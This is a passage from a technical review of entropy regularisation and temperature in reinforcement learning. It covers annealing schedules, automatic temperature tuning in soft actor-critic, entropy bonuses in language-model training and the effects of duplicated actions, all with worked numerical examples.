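The two limits preserve different kinds of diversity. With a single temperature, the agent spreads its actions as evenly as possible on average over the long run, and will nearly abandon a good action now to have more choice later. Decoupled temperatures make it spread its actions evenly over the optimal ones in each state, whatever comes next. The decoupled policy is not optimal for the entropy objective at any given temperature. Jhaveri and colleagues accept this because they can predict the policy's limit and prove that it exists in some problems with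 infinitely many states or actions, where it is unclear whether the single-temperature policies converge. Their result doesn't establish how low the temperatures must be to get within a given distance of the limit.

The difference matters when a designer uses the reference policy to discourage something. Jhaveri and colleagues give the example of a controversial phrase that a language model should avoid where it can but may sometimes need. Giving the phrase a low reference probability works under decoupling, because the phrase stays rare wherever an equally good alternative exists. With a single temperature, a low reference probability may not be enough. An agent whose reference policy enters the green room only 1% of the time still enters it 84% of the time in the limit.

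How an agent breaks a tie does not change the expected reward, but it can change the risk. In another of their demonstrations, the agent reaches a choice between a guaranteed total of 2 points and an even chance of 4 or nothing. The two methods produced different distributions of total reward with the same average.

### Actions on a continuous scale

The limit can miss the optimum when there are infinitely many actions. Jhaveri and colleagues consider an agent that picks a number between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of 1 for exactly ½ and 0 for anything else. The reference policy is uniform. Always picking ½ would earn the maximum reward of 1, but its divergence from the reference is infinite, and any policy with a finite divergence picks exactly ½ with probability zero. The uniform policy is therefore the best one at every positive temperature α, and the expected reward is still 0 in the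 limit as α goes to zero.

The example is artificial, since random sampling cannot find a reward confined to a single point. If the rewarded numbers fill a band of width 0.001, the agent lands in it half the time at α = 0.145, and if the width is 0.000001, it does so at α = 0.072. The limit reaches the optimum whenever the reference gives some probability to the best actions, and also when rewards vary continuously and the reference covers the whole range.

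Even then, the loss may no longer shrink exponentially, because there is no gap between the best action and its neighbours. Suppose actions can be any real number and the reward falls with the square of the distance from the best one. The softmax policy is then a bell curve around the best action, and its expected loss is half the temperature, α/2, however sharp the reward peak is. A sharper peak increases the loss from an error of a given size but also narrows the curve, and the two effects cancel.

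### Why practitioners anneal

Many practitioners start with a high temperature and lower it as learning proceeds, partly to encourage exploration early on. *Optimal scheduling of entropy regulariser for continuous-time linear-quadratic reinforcement learning* (2022) explains that random actions help the agent learn about its surroundings but also give some probability to suboptimal actions.

Another reason to start with a high temperature is that early value estimates are unreliable. An agent usually estimates the value of a state from the estimated values of the actions available there. If ten actions are all worth 0 and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 on average. An agent that uses the highest estimate as the state's value passes this error on to earlier states. With a uniform reference, the soft value V lies between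 the mean and the maximum of the estimates, approaching the mean at high temperatures and the maximum at low ones. A high temperature therefore reduces the overestimate while the agent has little data.

Hu, Abbeel and Fox (2021), in *Count-Based Temperature Scheduling for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, turn this reasoning into a schedule. They start from a formula that Fox derived in 2019 for states with two actions, which removes the bias by setting α to the variance of the estimated gap divided by twice its mean. The variance of an average falls like 1/n as the number of observations n grows, so the temperature should too. Their rule is

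α(s) = 1/(κ × n(s)),

where n(s) is the number of times the agent has updated its estimates for state s, and κ is a constant that they set to 0.01. A state has a temperature of 1 after 100 updates and 0.01 after 10,000. A state that the agent first reaches late in training starts hot, even if the rest have cooled.

In a video game the agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice, so Hu and colleagues replace the count with an estimate from a separate model that predicts how likely each screen is. If seeing a screen once more would raise its predicted probability from ρ to ρ′, its effective count is ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ). For a screen seen 5 times in 100, plain frequencies give ρ = 5/100 and ρ′ = 6/101, and the formula returns 5.

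The first test of the schedule was a walk along five states in which the best policy earns 0.6 and every reward has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaged over 1,000 runs, count-based scheduling learned faster and earned more within 300 episodes than three fixed temperatures or ordinary Q-learning, which has no entropy term. It also had the highest average score in four of six Atari games, while a fixed temperature of 0.01 did best in the other two, Pong and Space Invaders. The Atari evidence is weak because each average comes from only three runs and the scores varied widely. In Breakout, the count-based agent scored 8.2 with a standard deviation of 6.1, against 5.9 for the best alternative.

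### Cooling too fast

If the agent also uses the temperature to choose its actions, lowering it too early can leave the agent stuck with a poor action. In *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017) study a learner that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, using a softmax over the averages it has observed so far. They measure its regret, the total reward it loses compared with always picking the best option.

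In Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' example, one option always pays ½, and the other pays 1 with a probability slightly above ½ and 0 otherwise. If the better option pays 0 on its first trial, its observed average is 0, and the learner needs some randomness to try it again. They prove that if α is below 1/(2 log t) in every round t, there is a fixed chance that the learner never tries it again, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Suppose the better option pays 1 with probability 0.6, and the learner tries each option once and then uses α = 1/(4 log t). The better option pays 0 on its first trial 40% of the time. The chance of a retry in round t is then 1/(1 + t²), which shrinks so quickly that 68% of these learners never retry. Over a quarter of all learners therefore choose the worse option in every later round.

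Cooling too slowly also loses reward. Even a learner that knows the average rewards exactly must lower α at least as fast as roughly Δ/log t, or it will pick the worse option too often. When Δ is below ½, this is faster than the rate that is dangerous if used from the start. A learner can avoid both problems by keeping α high for a while and then lowering it quickly, but it needs to know Δ and the total number of rounds to decide how long to wait. For two options with a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the waiting period in the proof is about 120,000 rounds.

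Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues solve the problem by giving each option its own temperature. Softmax choice is equivalent to adding random noise of size α to every estimate and picking the highest total. They scale each option's noise by 1/√N, where N is the number of times the learner has tried that option, so a rarely tried option keeps a good chance of another trial. Regret over T rounds then grows only as (log T)², and the learner doesn't need to know the gap.

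The count-based schedule of Hu and colleagues eventually cools much faster than 1/(2 log t), but their agent does not rely on it to explore. The agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, except on a small share of steps, when it picks one at random. It uses the temperature only to calculate those values.

The temperature can safely be lowered much faster when the agent has nothing left to discover. In *Entropy annealing for policy mirror descent in continuous time and space*, Sethi, Šiška and Zhang (2024) analyse training with exact gradients, so the agent knows how every small change in its policy would affect its results. They separate the error due to unfinished optimisation from the error due to the temperature, and choose schedules that balance the two. With finitely many actions, a temperature of α = 1/(s + 1) at training time s gives an error of order 1/S after a total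 time S. For general action sets, α = 1/√(s + 1) gives an error of about 1/√S, under further conditions. *Randomized Optimal Switching Problem and Related Mirror Descent Flow* (2026) proves convergence under the same square-root schedule for problems in which a controller switches between modes of operation, but leaves open how well the method works with noisy estimates.

Both schedules would be far too fast for the learner with two unknown options, because any temperature that decays as a power of time eventually falls below 1/(2 log t). How fast the temperature can safely be lowered depends on what the agent still has to learn.

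### What annealing implies about preference

Annealing the temperature is simpler to explain as a way to explore than as a taste for variety that fades as data accumulate. On this reading, the agent's only objective is reward, and spreading its choices is useful while its estimates are poor. Like a diner who samples a menu only to find the best dish, it gives up less reward to try unfamiliar options as it learns, but its objective stays the same. The same reading fits *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, by Xu, Hu and colleagues, which lowers a target for the entropy instead of the temperature itself.

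In the limit, only a rule for breaking ties remains, and following it doesn't reduce expected reward. One could call this the weakest kind of preference for variety, like that of a shopper who buys a different brand each week as long as the prices are identical. Any difference in reward, however small, overrides this preference, so it has no exchange rate. The rewards and the reference policy don't determine the rule. With both held fixed, the agent in the two-room example enters the green room 99.8% of the time under one method and 50% under the other.

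The rule is also fragile in practice, because an agent that learns from data almost never estimates two equal values as exactly equal. Suppose two actions have the same true value but their estimates differ by 0.001. At α = 0.01 the agent splits its choices 52.5% to 47.5%, but at α = 0.0001 it takes the action with the higher estimate 99.995% of the time. To keep the split even, the designer has to stop lowering the temperature while it is still well above the error in the estimates, and at that temperature the agent also chooses slightly worse actions some of the time.

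## How does automatic tuning choose the temperature?

In automatic tuning, the designer sets a target entropy, and the algorithm raises the temperature α during training when the policy's entropy is below the target and lowers it when the entropy is above. An annealing schedule instead needs a starting temperature and a rate of cooling, and good values for both depend on the scale of the rewards. Haarnoja and colleagues introduced automatic tuning for soft actor-critic in 2018 because that scale varies between tasks and also changes within a task as the policy improves.

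### The constrained problem and its dual

The agent maximises expected total reward subject to a constraint: at every time step, its average entropy must be at least h, the target. For a single choice, this is the problem that defines the frontier F(h). To find the right temperature, let

g(α) = the maximum over all policies of [expected reward + α × (H(π) − h)].

The expression in brackets is the Lagrangian from the derivation of the frontier. For any α ≥ 0, its maximum is at least F(h), so each temperature gives an upper bound on the attainable reward. The dual problem is to find the temperature that gives the lowest bound. Since expected reward is linear in the action probabilities and entropy is concave, the lowest bound equals F(h).

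If two actions have rewards of 1 and 0 and the entropy target is 0.5 nats, the bound is 0.813 at α = 0.5, 0.800 at α = 0.72 and 0.813 at α = 1. The minimum is at α = 0.72, where the softmax policy takes the better action 80% of the time, gets an average reward of 0.8 and has an entropy of 0.5 nats.

By the envelope theorem, the slope of g is H − h, where H is the entropy of the best policy at the current temperature. Moving downhill gives the update

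α ← α − λ × (H − h),

where λ is the step size. In code, this is one step of gradient descent on the loss J(α) = α × (H − h), with the policy held fixed. In the example, an agent that starts at α = 1 has an entropy of 0.582 nats. With λ = 1, the first update lowers α by 0.082 to 0.918. Entropy falls to 0.564, the next update lowers α to 0.854, and the sequence converges to 0.72. Had the entropy been 0.4 nats, the first update would have raised α by 0.1.

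For tasks with many steps, Haarnoja and colleagues solve the problem backwards from the last step, with a separate temperature for each step. Their practical algorithm uses a single α and alternates small updates to the value estimates, the policy and the temperature, without waiting for any of them to settle. The proof that this converges requires convexity, which neural networks lack, but they found that it worked. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* keeps α positive by adjusting its logarithm. The constraint needs no upper limit on entropy. An agent that can observe everything relevant earns the most reward by acting deterministically, so maximizing reward already pushes entropy down to the target.

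*Regularization of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms with Automatic Temperature Adjustment* (You, 2023) identifies an error in the derivation. In the constrained problem, each future step contributes α × (H − h), but the algorithm's value update uses α × H. According to the paper, leaving out the target h causes too much exploration when h is positive and too little when it is negative. However, if every run has the same length, the missing term changes every action's value by the same amount, which doesn't affect the softmax policy because it depends only on differences between values. The omission matters when an action can end the run. With a target of −6 nats (entropy can be negative when actions are continuous) and α = 0.1, an agent exactly at its target loses 0.6 points at every step, and a walking robot could avoid that loss by falling over. With the target included, the entropy term would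 average zero. The paper demonstrates the error on one pendulum task with one random seed, which is weak evidence of how often it matters in practice.

### Why the constraint applies to an average

Haarnoja and colleagues constrain the average entropy across states. They rejected forcing the entropy to a fixed value because an agent should be free to vary its actions where the best one is uncertain and to act almost deterministically where one is clearly better. Under the average constraint, a single α divides the entropy between states efficiently, as in the earlier example of the small and large choices.

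The algorithm computes the average entropy over states drawn from its replay buffer, a store of past experience. Some of those states come from older policies, so the average entropy in the states the agent currently visits can differ from the target.

Automatic tuning sets a target entropy and adjusts the temperature α until the policy meets it, whereas a fixed temperature lets the entropy vary with the rewards. If both rewards in the two-action example become ten times as large, the tuned temperature rises from 0.72 to 7.2 and the policy stays the same.

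### The usual target for continuous actions

When an action is a number, such as a motor command, the policy is a probability density. A uniform density over an interval of width w has an entropy of log w, which is negative when w is below 1. For a command between −1 and 1, the maximum entropy is log 2, or 0.693 nats.

Haarnoja and colleagues set the target entropy to minus the number of action dimensions. The target is −6 nats for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with six motor commands, and −17 for a simulated humanoid with 17. This averages −1 nat per dimension, which is the entropy of a uniform distribution over a width of 0.368, about 18% of the action range, or of a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The constraint applies to the total across dimensions, so HalfCheetah could have −5 nats in one joint and −0.2 in each of the other five.

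The 2018 papers do not derive this rule, but it has become the default. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives it, with the caveat that safety-critical control may need a more conservative target.

Some recent methods specify the spread directly. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) replaces the entropy target with a target standard deviation, on the grounds that it is easier to interpret and more consistent across tasks. *SCQ* (2026) uses a modified, bounded measure of entropy and computes its target from a standard deviation of 0.1 per dimension. On the ordinary measure, a bell curve of that width has an entropy of about −0.88 nats, close to the usual target of −1 per dimension. The designer still has to choose the standard deviation in both methods.

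Other designers set targets far from the default. Chin, Venkateshkumar and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control*, train an underwater vehicle with eight thrusters to follow a pipeline. They set the entropy target to −1.8 nats instead of the usual −8, which corresponds to a uniform spread over 40% of each thruster's range. They also stop α from falling below 0.018, so that it can decay without vanishing. When α reaches this floor, the temperature is the minimum the designer chose, and the entropy may stay above the target.

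### Targets for discrete actions

With n discrete actions, designers usually express the target entropy as a fraction of the maximum, log n. According to Xu and colleagues, Christodoulou suggested 98% in 2019. A policy with that target can only slightly favour high-reward actions. With nine actions, a policy that has 98% of the maximum entropy in every state can take its most likely action at most 21% of the time. A 50% target equals the entropy of an even choice among three of the nine actions.

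Xu and colleagues report that agents trained with the 98% target learned good policies in some environments but performed poorly in most. A very low target instead makes α fall quickly towards zero, so the policy becomes nearly deterministic while the value estimates are still poor. In the game MsPacman, where the target was too low for the policy to reach, α kept falling exponentially.

One remedy is to lower the target entropy gradually from its maximum, log n. The algorithm tracks a moving average of the policy's entropy and how much the entropy varies. Once the average is close to the target and has stopped fluctuating, it multiplies the target by a constant factor below one. In MsPacman, this did much better than a schedule that lowered the target from 98% to 1% of the maximum at fixed times. Under that schedule, α became extremely high early in training.

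Xu and colleagues compared the annealed target with constant targets of 98%, 50% and 1% in 24 environments, most of them Atari games. The annealed target came first in eight, more than any of the constants. An even split among the four methods would have given each six, so the advantage is modest. Annealing also adds three settings, which are the factor and the two thresholds that define "close" and "stopped fluctuating". In MsPacman, changing the threshold for fluctuation altered how fast the target fell but made little difference to the score.

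Decreasing entropy targets are still used. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) uses one in its version of the algorithm to make the policy less random as training proceeds.

### The experiments of 2018

The original evidence for automatic tuning comes from simulated robots. Haarnoja and colleagues compared an automatically tuned agent with one whose fixed temperature they tuned separately for each environment, using five random seeds for each. They concluded that automatic tuning worked well in every environment and removed the need to tune the temperature by hand. *Learning to Walk* ran a similar comparison on four benchmarks and found performance "practically identical or better".

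Automatic tuning saved the most work on a simulated Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. Reward scales between 1 and 10 worked well on the benchmark tasks, but the Minitaur needed a scale roughly a hundred times as large. Searching for a good fixed temperature took about ten times as many samples as a single training run. The automatically tuned agent used the same settings as on the benchmarks, and its higher entropy helped it escape a common failure in which the robot dives forward and falls.

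The paper also reports a test of whether automatic tuning controlled entropy. On HalfCheetah with a target of −13 nats, the policy's entropy reached the target early and stayed there. With a fixed temperature, entropy drifted down throughout training as the estimated values grew relative to the temperature.

Haarnoja and colleagues evaluated soft actor-critic using the policy's mean action instead of a random draw from the policy. The spread of the agent's actions therefore affected the scores only through its effect on learning. An agent with a standard deviation of 0.09 and one with 0.2 would get the same score if their mean actions were the same. These experiments support using a target entropy to aid learning, but they don't establish how much the finished agent's actions should vary.

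### How sensitive are the results to the target?

*Learning to Walk* found that roughly the same wide range of entropy targets worked in all of its environments. Xu and colleagues, working with discrete actions, found that the best constant target depended "extremely" on the environment. They suggest that the results differ because a bell-curve policy can change its width without moving its mean, so learning the best action is largely separate from setting the entropy, whereas with discrete actions the same probabilities determine both. Evaluating with the mean action would increase the difference, since it hides any loss from a spread that is too large.

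*Mind Your Entropy* provides a more recent test with continuous actions. It scales the usual target by a factor ρ, so that a larger ρ means less entropy, and reports the average return on the simulated humanoid over five runs:

| ρ | Ordinary target (DSAC-T) | Trajectory target (DSAC-E) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,829 | 11,382 |
| 10 | 11,079 | 12,118 |
| 20 | 11,455 | 12,542 |
| 30 | 11,182 | 11,747 |

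DSAC-T is a variant of soft actor-critic. Its return varied by only 6% although the target changed thirtyfold, which fits the finding of 2018.

DSAC-E, the paper's proposed method, constrains the discounted sum of entropy over a whole trajectory. It learns separate value functions for future reward and future entropy. To update the temperature, it adds the entropy of the current action to the expected future entropy and compares the sum with a budget of ρ × h/(1 − γ), where h is the usual single-step target. With γ = 0.99, the budget is 100ρ times that target. An agent can act randomly early in a run and precisely later, as long as the total fits the budget. The reward values do not include α, so they stay stable when the temperature changes.

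The 2018 constraint applies to entropy averaged over states. The new constraint differs mainly by taking into account the entropy that comes after each state. The paper overstates the difference when it justifies the change by arguing that existing methods require the same entropy in every state.

In the main comparison, DSAC-E's return on the humanoid was 15.8% higher than DSAC-T's, but DSAC-E used ρ = 20 and DSAC-T used ρ = 1. At equal values of ρ, DSAC-E's advantage in the table is 5% to 9%. DSAC-E is also more sensitive to its target, with returns that vary by 10%.

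The paper sets ρ by hand. It uses 20 for the humanoid and one other walking robot, because both fall easily when their actions are too random, and 1 for the other six tasks. If the agent spread its budget evenly over time and over the humanoid's 17 dimensions, ρ = 20 would mean −20 nats per dimension, equivalent to a uniform spread over about a billionth of the range. The method's best setting on this task therefore requires almost no randomness. The theoretical argument for choosing a good budget does not settle the value either, because it shows that a smaller budget raises an upper bound on return, which does not guarantee a higher return.

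### Fixed entropy bonuses in language models

The usual entropy bonus adds α times the average entropy per token to the objective, to counter the early loss of entropy in language models trained on problems with checkable answers. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that the bonus's effect was highly sensitive to both α and the training data, which made α hard to choose in advance.

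Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, show how narrow the useful range of entropy coefficients can be. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a coefficient of 0.001 caused no trouble, but with 0.005 entropy exploded at step 40. The model's choice of first token became almost uniform over the whole vocabulary, and its answers turned into meaningless strings.

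Jiang and colleagues attribute the explosion in entropy to the number of available tokens and the length of the answers. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and is certain of its next one. Moving 1% of the probability to one sensible alternative adds 0.056 nats of entropy, while spreading that 1% over the entire vocabulary adds 0.175. The entropy bonus is therefore about three times as large for nonsense as for a real alternative. Length matters because, if every token has a 1% chance of being nonsense, an answer of 1,000 tokens has only a 0.004% chance of containing none. Jiang and colleagues suggest that each uncertain token also makes the text after it more uncertain, so the uncertainty compounds.

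Entropy is more likely to explode because the reward stops counteracting the entropy bonus than because the explosion improves the objective. GRPO and its relatives compare each answer with others to the same problem, so once all the answers are wrong, the reward gives no direction and only the entropy bonus still moves the policy. The explosion itself appears to be a bad trade. Uniform choice among 150,000 tokens has 11.9 nats of entropy, worth 0.06 points at an exchange rate of α = 0.005, whereas a correct answer is worth 1 point and the untrained model already averaged 21% on the test problems.

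A bonus small enough to be safe may achieve little. Jiang and colleagues compared several methods on five mathematics benchmarks, starting from Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average accuracy | Accuracy by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.3% | 39.9% |
| Dr.GRPO | 44.2% | 48.7% |
| Dr.GRPO with a plain entropy bonus | 44.5% | 49.2% |
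| SIREN, their own method | 46.1% | 54.6% |

The plain entropy bonus added 0.3 points to average accuracy. SIREN applies the entropy term only to the most probable tokens at each position, and only at the positions where the model is most uncertain. It also holds entropy near a target. The comparison does not separate the effect of the target from the effect of selecting tokens and positions.

A constant entropy coefficient can also cause problems that don't show up in accuracy scores. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* compared constant and adaptive coefficients in an otherwise identical method. The scores were similar, but with the constant coefficient, entropy rose sharply midway through training and the answers grew longer and repeated the same patterns of reasoning. The adaptive coefficient kept both entropy and answer length under control.

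### Holding a language model's entropy at a target

The Skywork report introduced an adaptive rule that Jin and colleagues describe in detail. If entropy is below the target, the algorithm applies an entropy bonus with the current coefficient and then raises the coefficient by a fixed amount. If entropy is at or above the target, it switches the bonus off and lowers the coefficient by the same amount. The change is the same size however far entropy is from the target, whereas the size of the update in soft actor-critic depends on that distance.

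Jin and colleagues used this adjustable bonus to hold entropy near its level before training, which they measured on 1,000 sampled training problems. During training, entropy first dropped sharply, then climbed back and fluctuated around the target. In separate runs with fixed coefficients, values of 0.001 and 0.002 reduced the model's overconfidence in its answers, while −0.001, which rewards low entropy, made it worse.

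SIREN also takes its target from the start of training, but it replaces the bonus with a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the entropy H and the target. Differentiating the penalty gives an effective temperature of 2c × (target − H), where c is the strength of the penalty. When entropy is above the target, this temperature is negative, so the agent would give up reward to lower its entropy. Soft actor-critic keeps α positive, so it cannot penalize entropy and relies on the rewards to bring it down.

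*EntroPIC* (2025) uses proportional-integral control, an engineering method that keeps many industrial processes at a set level. The integral part adds up past deviations from the target, much as the soft actor-critic update does, and the proportional part responds immediately to the current one. In the paper's experiments, the coefficient rose smoothly when entropy fell and dropped when entropy rose.

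*Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* (2026) applies the same approach to models that generate images piece by piece. It adjusts the coefficient to keep entropy near a target but ignores deviations of up to 0.015. The base coefficient also follows a schedule. It rises from zero over the first 5% of training, stays roughly constant, and falls during the last 15% so that the model can concentrate on reward. The designer therefore chooses a target, a tolerance and a schedule instead of one fixed coefficient.

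Researchers have also questioned whether one coefficient should apply to every problem and token. *PAEC* (2026) describes Adaptive Entropy Regularization, which varies the coefficient with the difficulty of the problem and sets its target entropy relative to the model's initial entropy. *PAEC*'s own method allocates entropy to particular positions in a long answer, since only a few decisions may determine which route a solution takes.

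Entropy can also change for reasons unrelated to the temperature. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the numerical format used in the calculations affects entropy. Its method controls entropy without a bonus, by modifying the advantages or the clipping limits. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes strong results both with and without explicit entropy bonuses, and concludes that the importance of these bonuses depends heavily on context.

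### Does tuning remove the arbitrary choice?

With automatic tuning, designers choose a target entropy instead of a temperature. This helps them because a target entropy does not depend on the unit of reward. One rule for setting the target could serve both the benchmark robots and the Minitaur, whose best reward scales differed by a factor of about a hundred. But neither the constrained problem nor its dual determines the target, h. Designers have used minus the number of dimensions, 98% of the maximum entropy, the entropy of an untrained model and a series of falling values. They judge these targets mainly by how well the agent learns.

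Tuning also makes α a poor measure of how much an agent values variety. Suppose the stakes rise, with the unit of reward unchanged, and the reward gap between two actions grows from 1 point to 10. An agent with a constant exchange rate of 0.72 points per nat would take the better action almost every time. The tuned agent raises its temperature to 7.2 and continues to take the worse action 20% of the time, so its average loss grows from 0.2 points to 2. The update rule responds only to entropy, so it treats higher stakes the same way as a change of unit.

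## Does a temperature keep its meaning when the actions are described differently?

An agent choosing between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0 at α = 0.5 takes the better one with probability 0.881. If an engineer lists the worse action as ten separate copies, that probability falls to 0.425, although only the description has changed. Each copy gets the softmax weight that the original had, so the ten together get ten times as much. This has the same effect as adding α × log 10, or 1.15 points, to the worse action's reward.

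When one action is best, a lower temperature shrinks this distortion. At α = 0.1, the agent takes the better action 99.95% of the time despite the copies. But if two actions tie and one of them has ten copies, the agent takes that one 10 times in 11 at every temperature, because α cancels out.

Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor tested duplicated actions in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their agent starts in the bottom right corner of a four-room grid and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the top left within 100 steps. It can move in four directions, but its list of actions contains "right" n times. With n = 35, a policy that chooses uniformly from this list moves right 92% of the time. As n grew, soft actor-critic stayed near the start and failed to reach the goal.

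Baram and colleagues instead reward the entropy of the next state rather than that of the action. When every action has a predictable effect, this merges all the actions that lead to the same state, and the agent in the first example would return to 0.881. To find the duplicates, they train a second model to predict the action from the states before and after it. The modified agent reached the goal. But the method depends on how the designer describes states. If the state records which of ten identical buttons the agent pressed, the buttons count as different again.

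### States with different numbers of actions

*Decoupling Regularization from the Action Space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) studies regularisers, which are terms such as entropy that a designer adds to the reward. Its first example resembles the two corridors. An agent can finish at once or move to a second state that has n ways of finishing. The first move earns r either way, and later moves earn nothing. Without discounting, the second state is worth α log n, so r and α cancel out of the softmax and the probability of finishing at once is 1/(n + 1) at every temperature. For n = 10, this is 9%.

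In their second example, one action ends the run and n others lead back to the same state. Every action earns a negative reward r. The probability of ending the run at each step is 1 − n × exp(r/α), provided that this is positive. With r = −1 and α = 0.5, an agent with one loop ends the run 86% of the time at each step, and an agent with seven loops does so only 5% of the time. With eight loops, the value of the state is infinite, because the agent gains more from the entropy of each further step than it loses in reward, so it never has a reason to stop.

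Mohammadpour and colleagues define the range of a regulariser as the difference between its highest and lowest values, which for entropy is log n with n actions. They prove that the range grows with the number of actions for a broad class of regularisers. Adding an action leaves the regulariser's value for a deterministic policy unchanged, but moves its value for the uniform policy further from that. An agent with a fixed temperature can therefore gain more from acting randomly in states with more actions.

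They propose dividing the regulariser by its range. For entropy, this gives a state with n actions an effective temperature of α/log n. In the branching example, the second state is then worth α for any n above 1, and the agent finishes at once with probability 1/3. In problems with deterministic transitions and no discounting, values stay finite whenever the reward for every step is below −α.

Dividing by the range does not stop duplicate actions from changing the policy. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, a coefficient of 0.347 gives an effective temperature of 0.5 when there are two actions. If the worse action is listed ten times, there are eleven actions and the effective temperature falls to 0.145. The agent then takes the better action 99.0% of the time, up from 88.1% with two actions. The duplicates now make the agent less random over the two distinct options, whereas under the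 plain bonus they made it favour the worse one.

### Experiments with the remedy

Mohammadpour and colleagues first use a grid with a variable number of dimensions. At each step the agent moves one unit along one dimension and loses 1 point, until it reaches the far corner. With α = 0.4 and γ = 0.99, ordinary soft Q-learning took a very long time to finish in more than six dimensions, while the version with normalised entropy stayed fairly close to the shortest path. This threshold is about where the entropy of a step can begin to outweigh the lost point. Six dimensions offer 12 moves, so the entropy is worth at most 0.4 × log 12 = 0.99 points per step. Seven dimensions offer 14 moves, which raises the maximum to 1.06.

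They also trained simulated robots from the DeepMind Control suite, a standard set of tasks, with a fixed temperature of 0.25. Normalising entropy did not reduce test reward and improved it on many tasks, including when they changed the range of the motor commands from ±1 to ±0.25 or ±4.

In the third experiment, on drug design, an agent builds a molecule from fragments. Some partial molecules offer many more places to add a fragment than others, so the plain entropy bonus draws the agent towards them. With normalised entropy, the agent had a higher median reward throughout training than either ordinary soft Q-learning or a generative flow network, a method designed to sample varied objects in proportion to their reward. It also found many diverse, high-reward molecules. This experiment is the most relevant to the argument because the number of actions varies from state to state, so no single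 α could have made the same correction.

### The usual entropy target

Mohammadpour and colleagues also criticise the usual target for automatic tuning, minus the number of action dimensions, because it ignores the range of the actions. They consider a single command between −0.005 and 0.005 and give its maximum entropy as −2, which is the base-10 logarithm of the width; in nats it is −4.6. Either way, the policy cannot reach the target of −1, so the temperature grows without limit. In their experiments, this happened with commands between −0.1 and 0.1, where the maximum is −1.6 nats, and the very high temperatures prevented learning.

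Their replacement is a weighted average of the highest possible entropy and the entropy of an effectively deterministic policy. They put a weight of 0.77 on the maximum, which roughly reproduces the usual target for commands between −1 and 1. For the second policy they use a uniform spread over a width of 0.001. That width is in the same units as the commands, so if an engineer rescales the commands to ±0.1 and leaves the width at 0.001, the target spread rises from about 17% of the range to 30%. To keep the same behaviour, the engineer has to rescale the width as well.

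With discrete actions, setting the entropy target as a fraction of the maximum, log n, has a related problem, because the right fraction depends on how finely the designer divides the actions. In *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces*, Flavin and Sen (2026) found that 50% of the maximum worked in standard tasks but failed in a shooting task with 300 discrete choices, which needed 10% or 20%. If three of the 300 choices are good, an even split among them has an entropy of 1.10 nats, or 19% of the maximum. If the grid were twice as fine in each direction, so that each shooting target covered four cells, 12 of 1,200 choices would be good, and the same behaviour would have 35% of the maximum entropy.

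### Several ways to make the same thing

Copies can also arise when the same object can be built in different orders. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three molecules, one of which can be built in two orders. When rewards are equal, the entropy bonus makes each sequence of steps equally likely, so this molecule appears half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (2023) describes the general pattern, in which an object's weight is multiplied by the number of paths to it.

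Deleu and colleagues correct the reward instead of the entropy. The designer chooses a backward policy, which assigns probabilities to the possible previous steps of each object, and adds α times the log probability of the path under that policy to the reward. If the backward policy makes the two orders equally likely, the reward for each falls by α × log 2, and the three molecules become equally common. They prove that with any backward policy, the probability of each finished object is proportional to exp(original reward/α).

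This goal conflicts with that of Mohammadpour and colleagues. Suppose all eleven ways of finishing in the branching example lead to different places. By Deleu and colleagues' standard, places with equal rewards should be equally likely, and the plain entropy bonus already gives each place a probability of 1/11. Mohammadpour and colleagues count this as a bias, and their remedy gives the immediate exit 1/3 and the other ten 1/15 each. The case for treating 1/11 as a bias is much stronger if the ten later exits all lead to the same place. The entropy formula contains no information about where the actions lead, so it can't be used to decide which goal is right.

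### Changing the units of a continuous action

For continuous actions, multiplying each of d action dimensions by c adds d × log c to the entropy. Mohammadpour and colleagues give the example of switching a robot's acceleration from metres per second squared to feet per minute squared. The numbers become 11,811 times as large, so each dimension adds 9.38 nats of entropy. At a fixed temperature, adding this constant doesn't change the best policy if all runs have the same length and every state has the same number of action dimensions.

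The constant matters under automatic tuning if the designer leaves the entropy target unchanged. For accelerations between −1 and 1 metre per second squared, the usual target of −1 nat corresponds to a uniform spread over 18% of the range. In the new unit, the same target corresponds to a spread over 0.0016% of the range. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning in Differentiable Multiphysics Simulation* (2024) normalises its entropy estimates, noting that continuous entropy depends on scale.

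The scale used to describe actions also matters when an action can end the run. In *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (2022), Yu, Zhang and Xu trained soft actor-critic on a chain of five positions, with a penalty of 0.05 points per step until the agent reaches the end. Commands lie between −1 and 1, so a uniform policy has an entropy of 0.69 nats and earns a bonus of 0.14 points per step at α = 0.2. This bonus exceeds the penalty, and the agent hardly ever finished. If the same commands were written as numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, the uniform policy would have zero entropy and earn no bonus. On an even smaller scale, entropy would be negative, and the agent would have an extra reason to end the run early.

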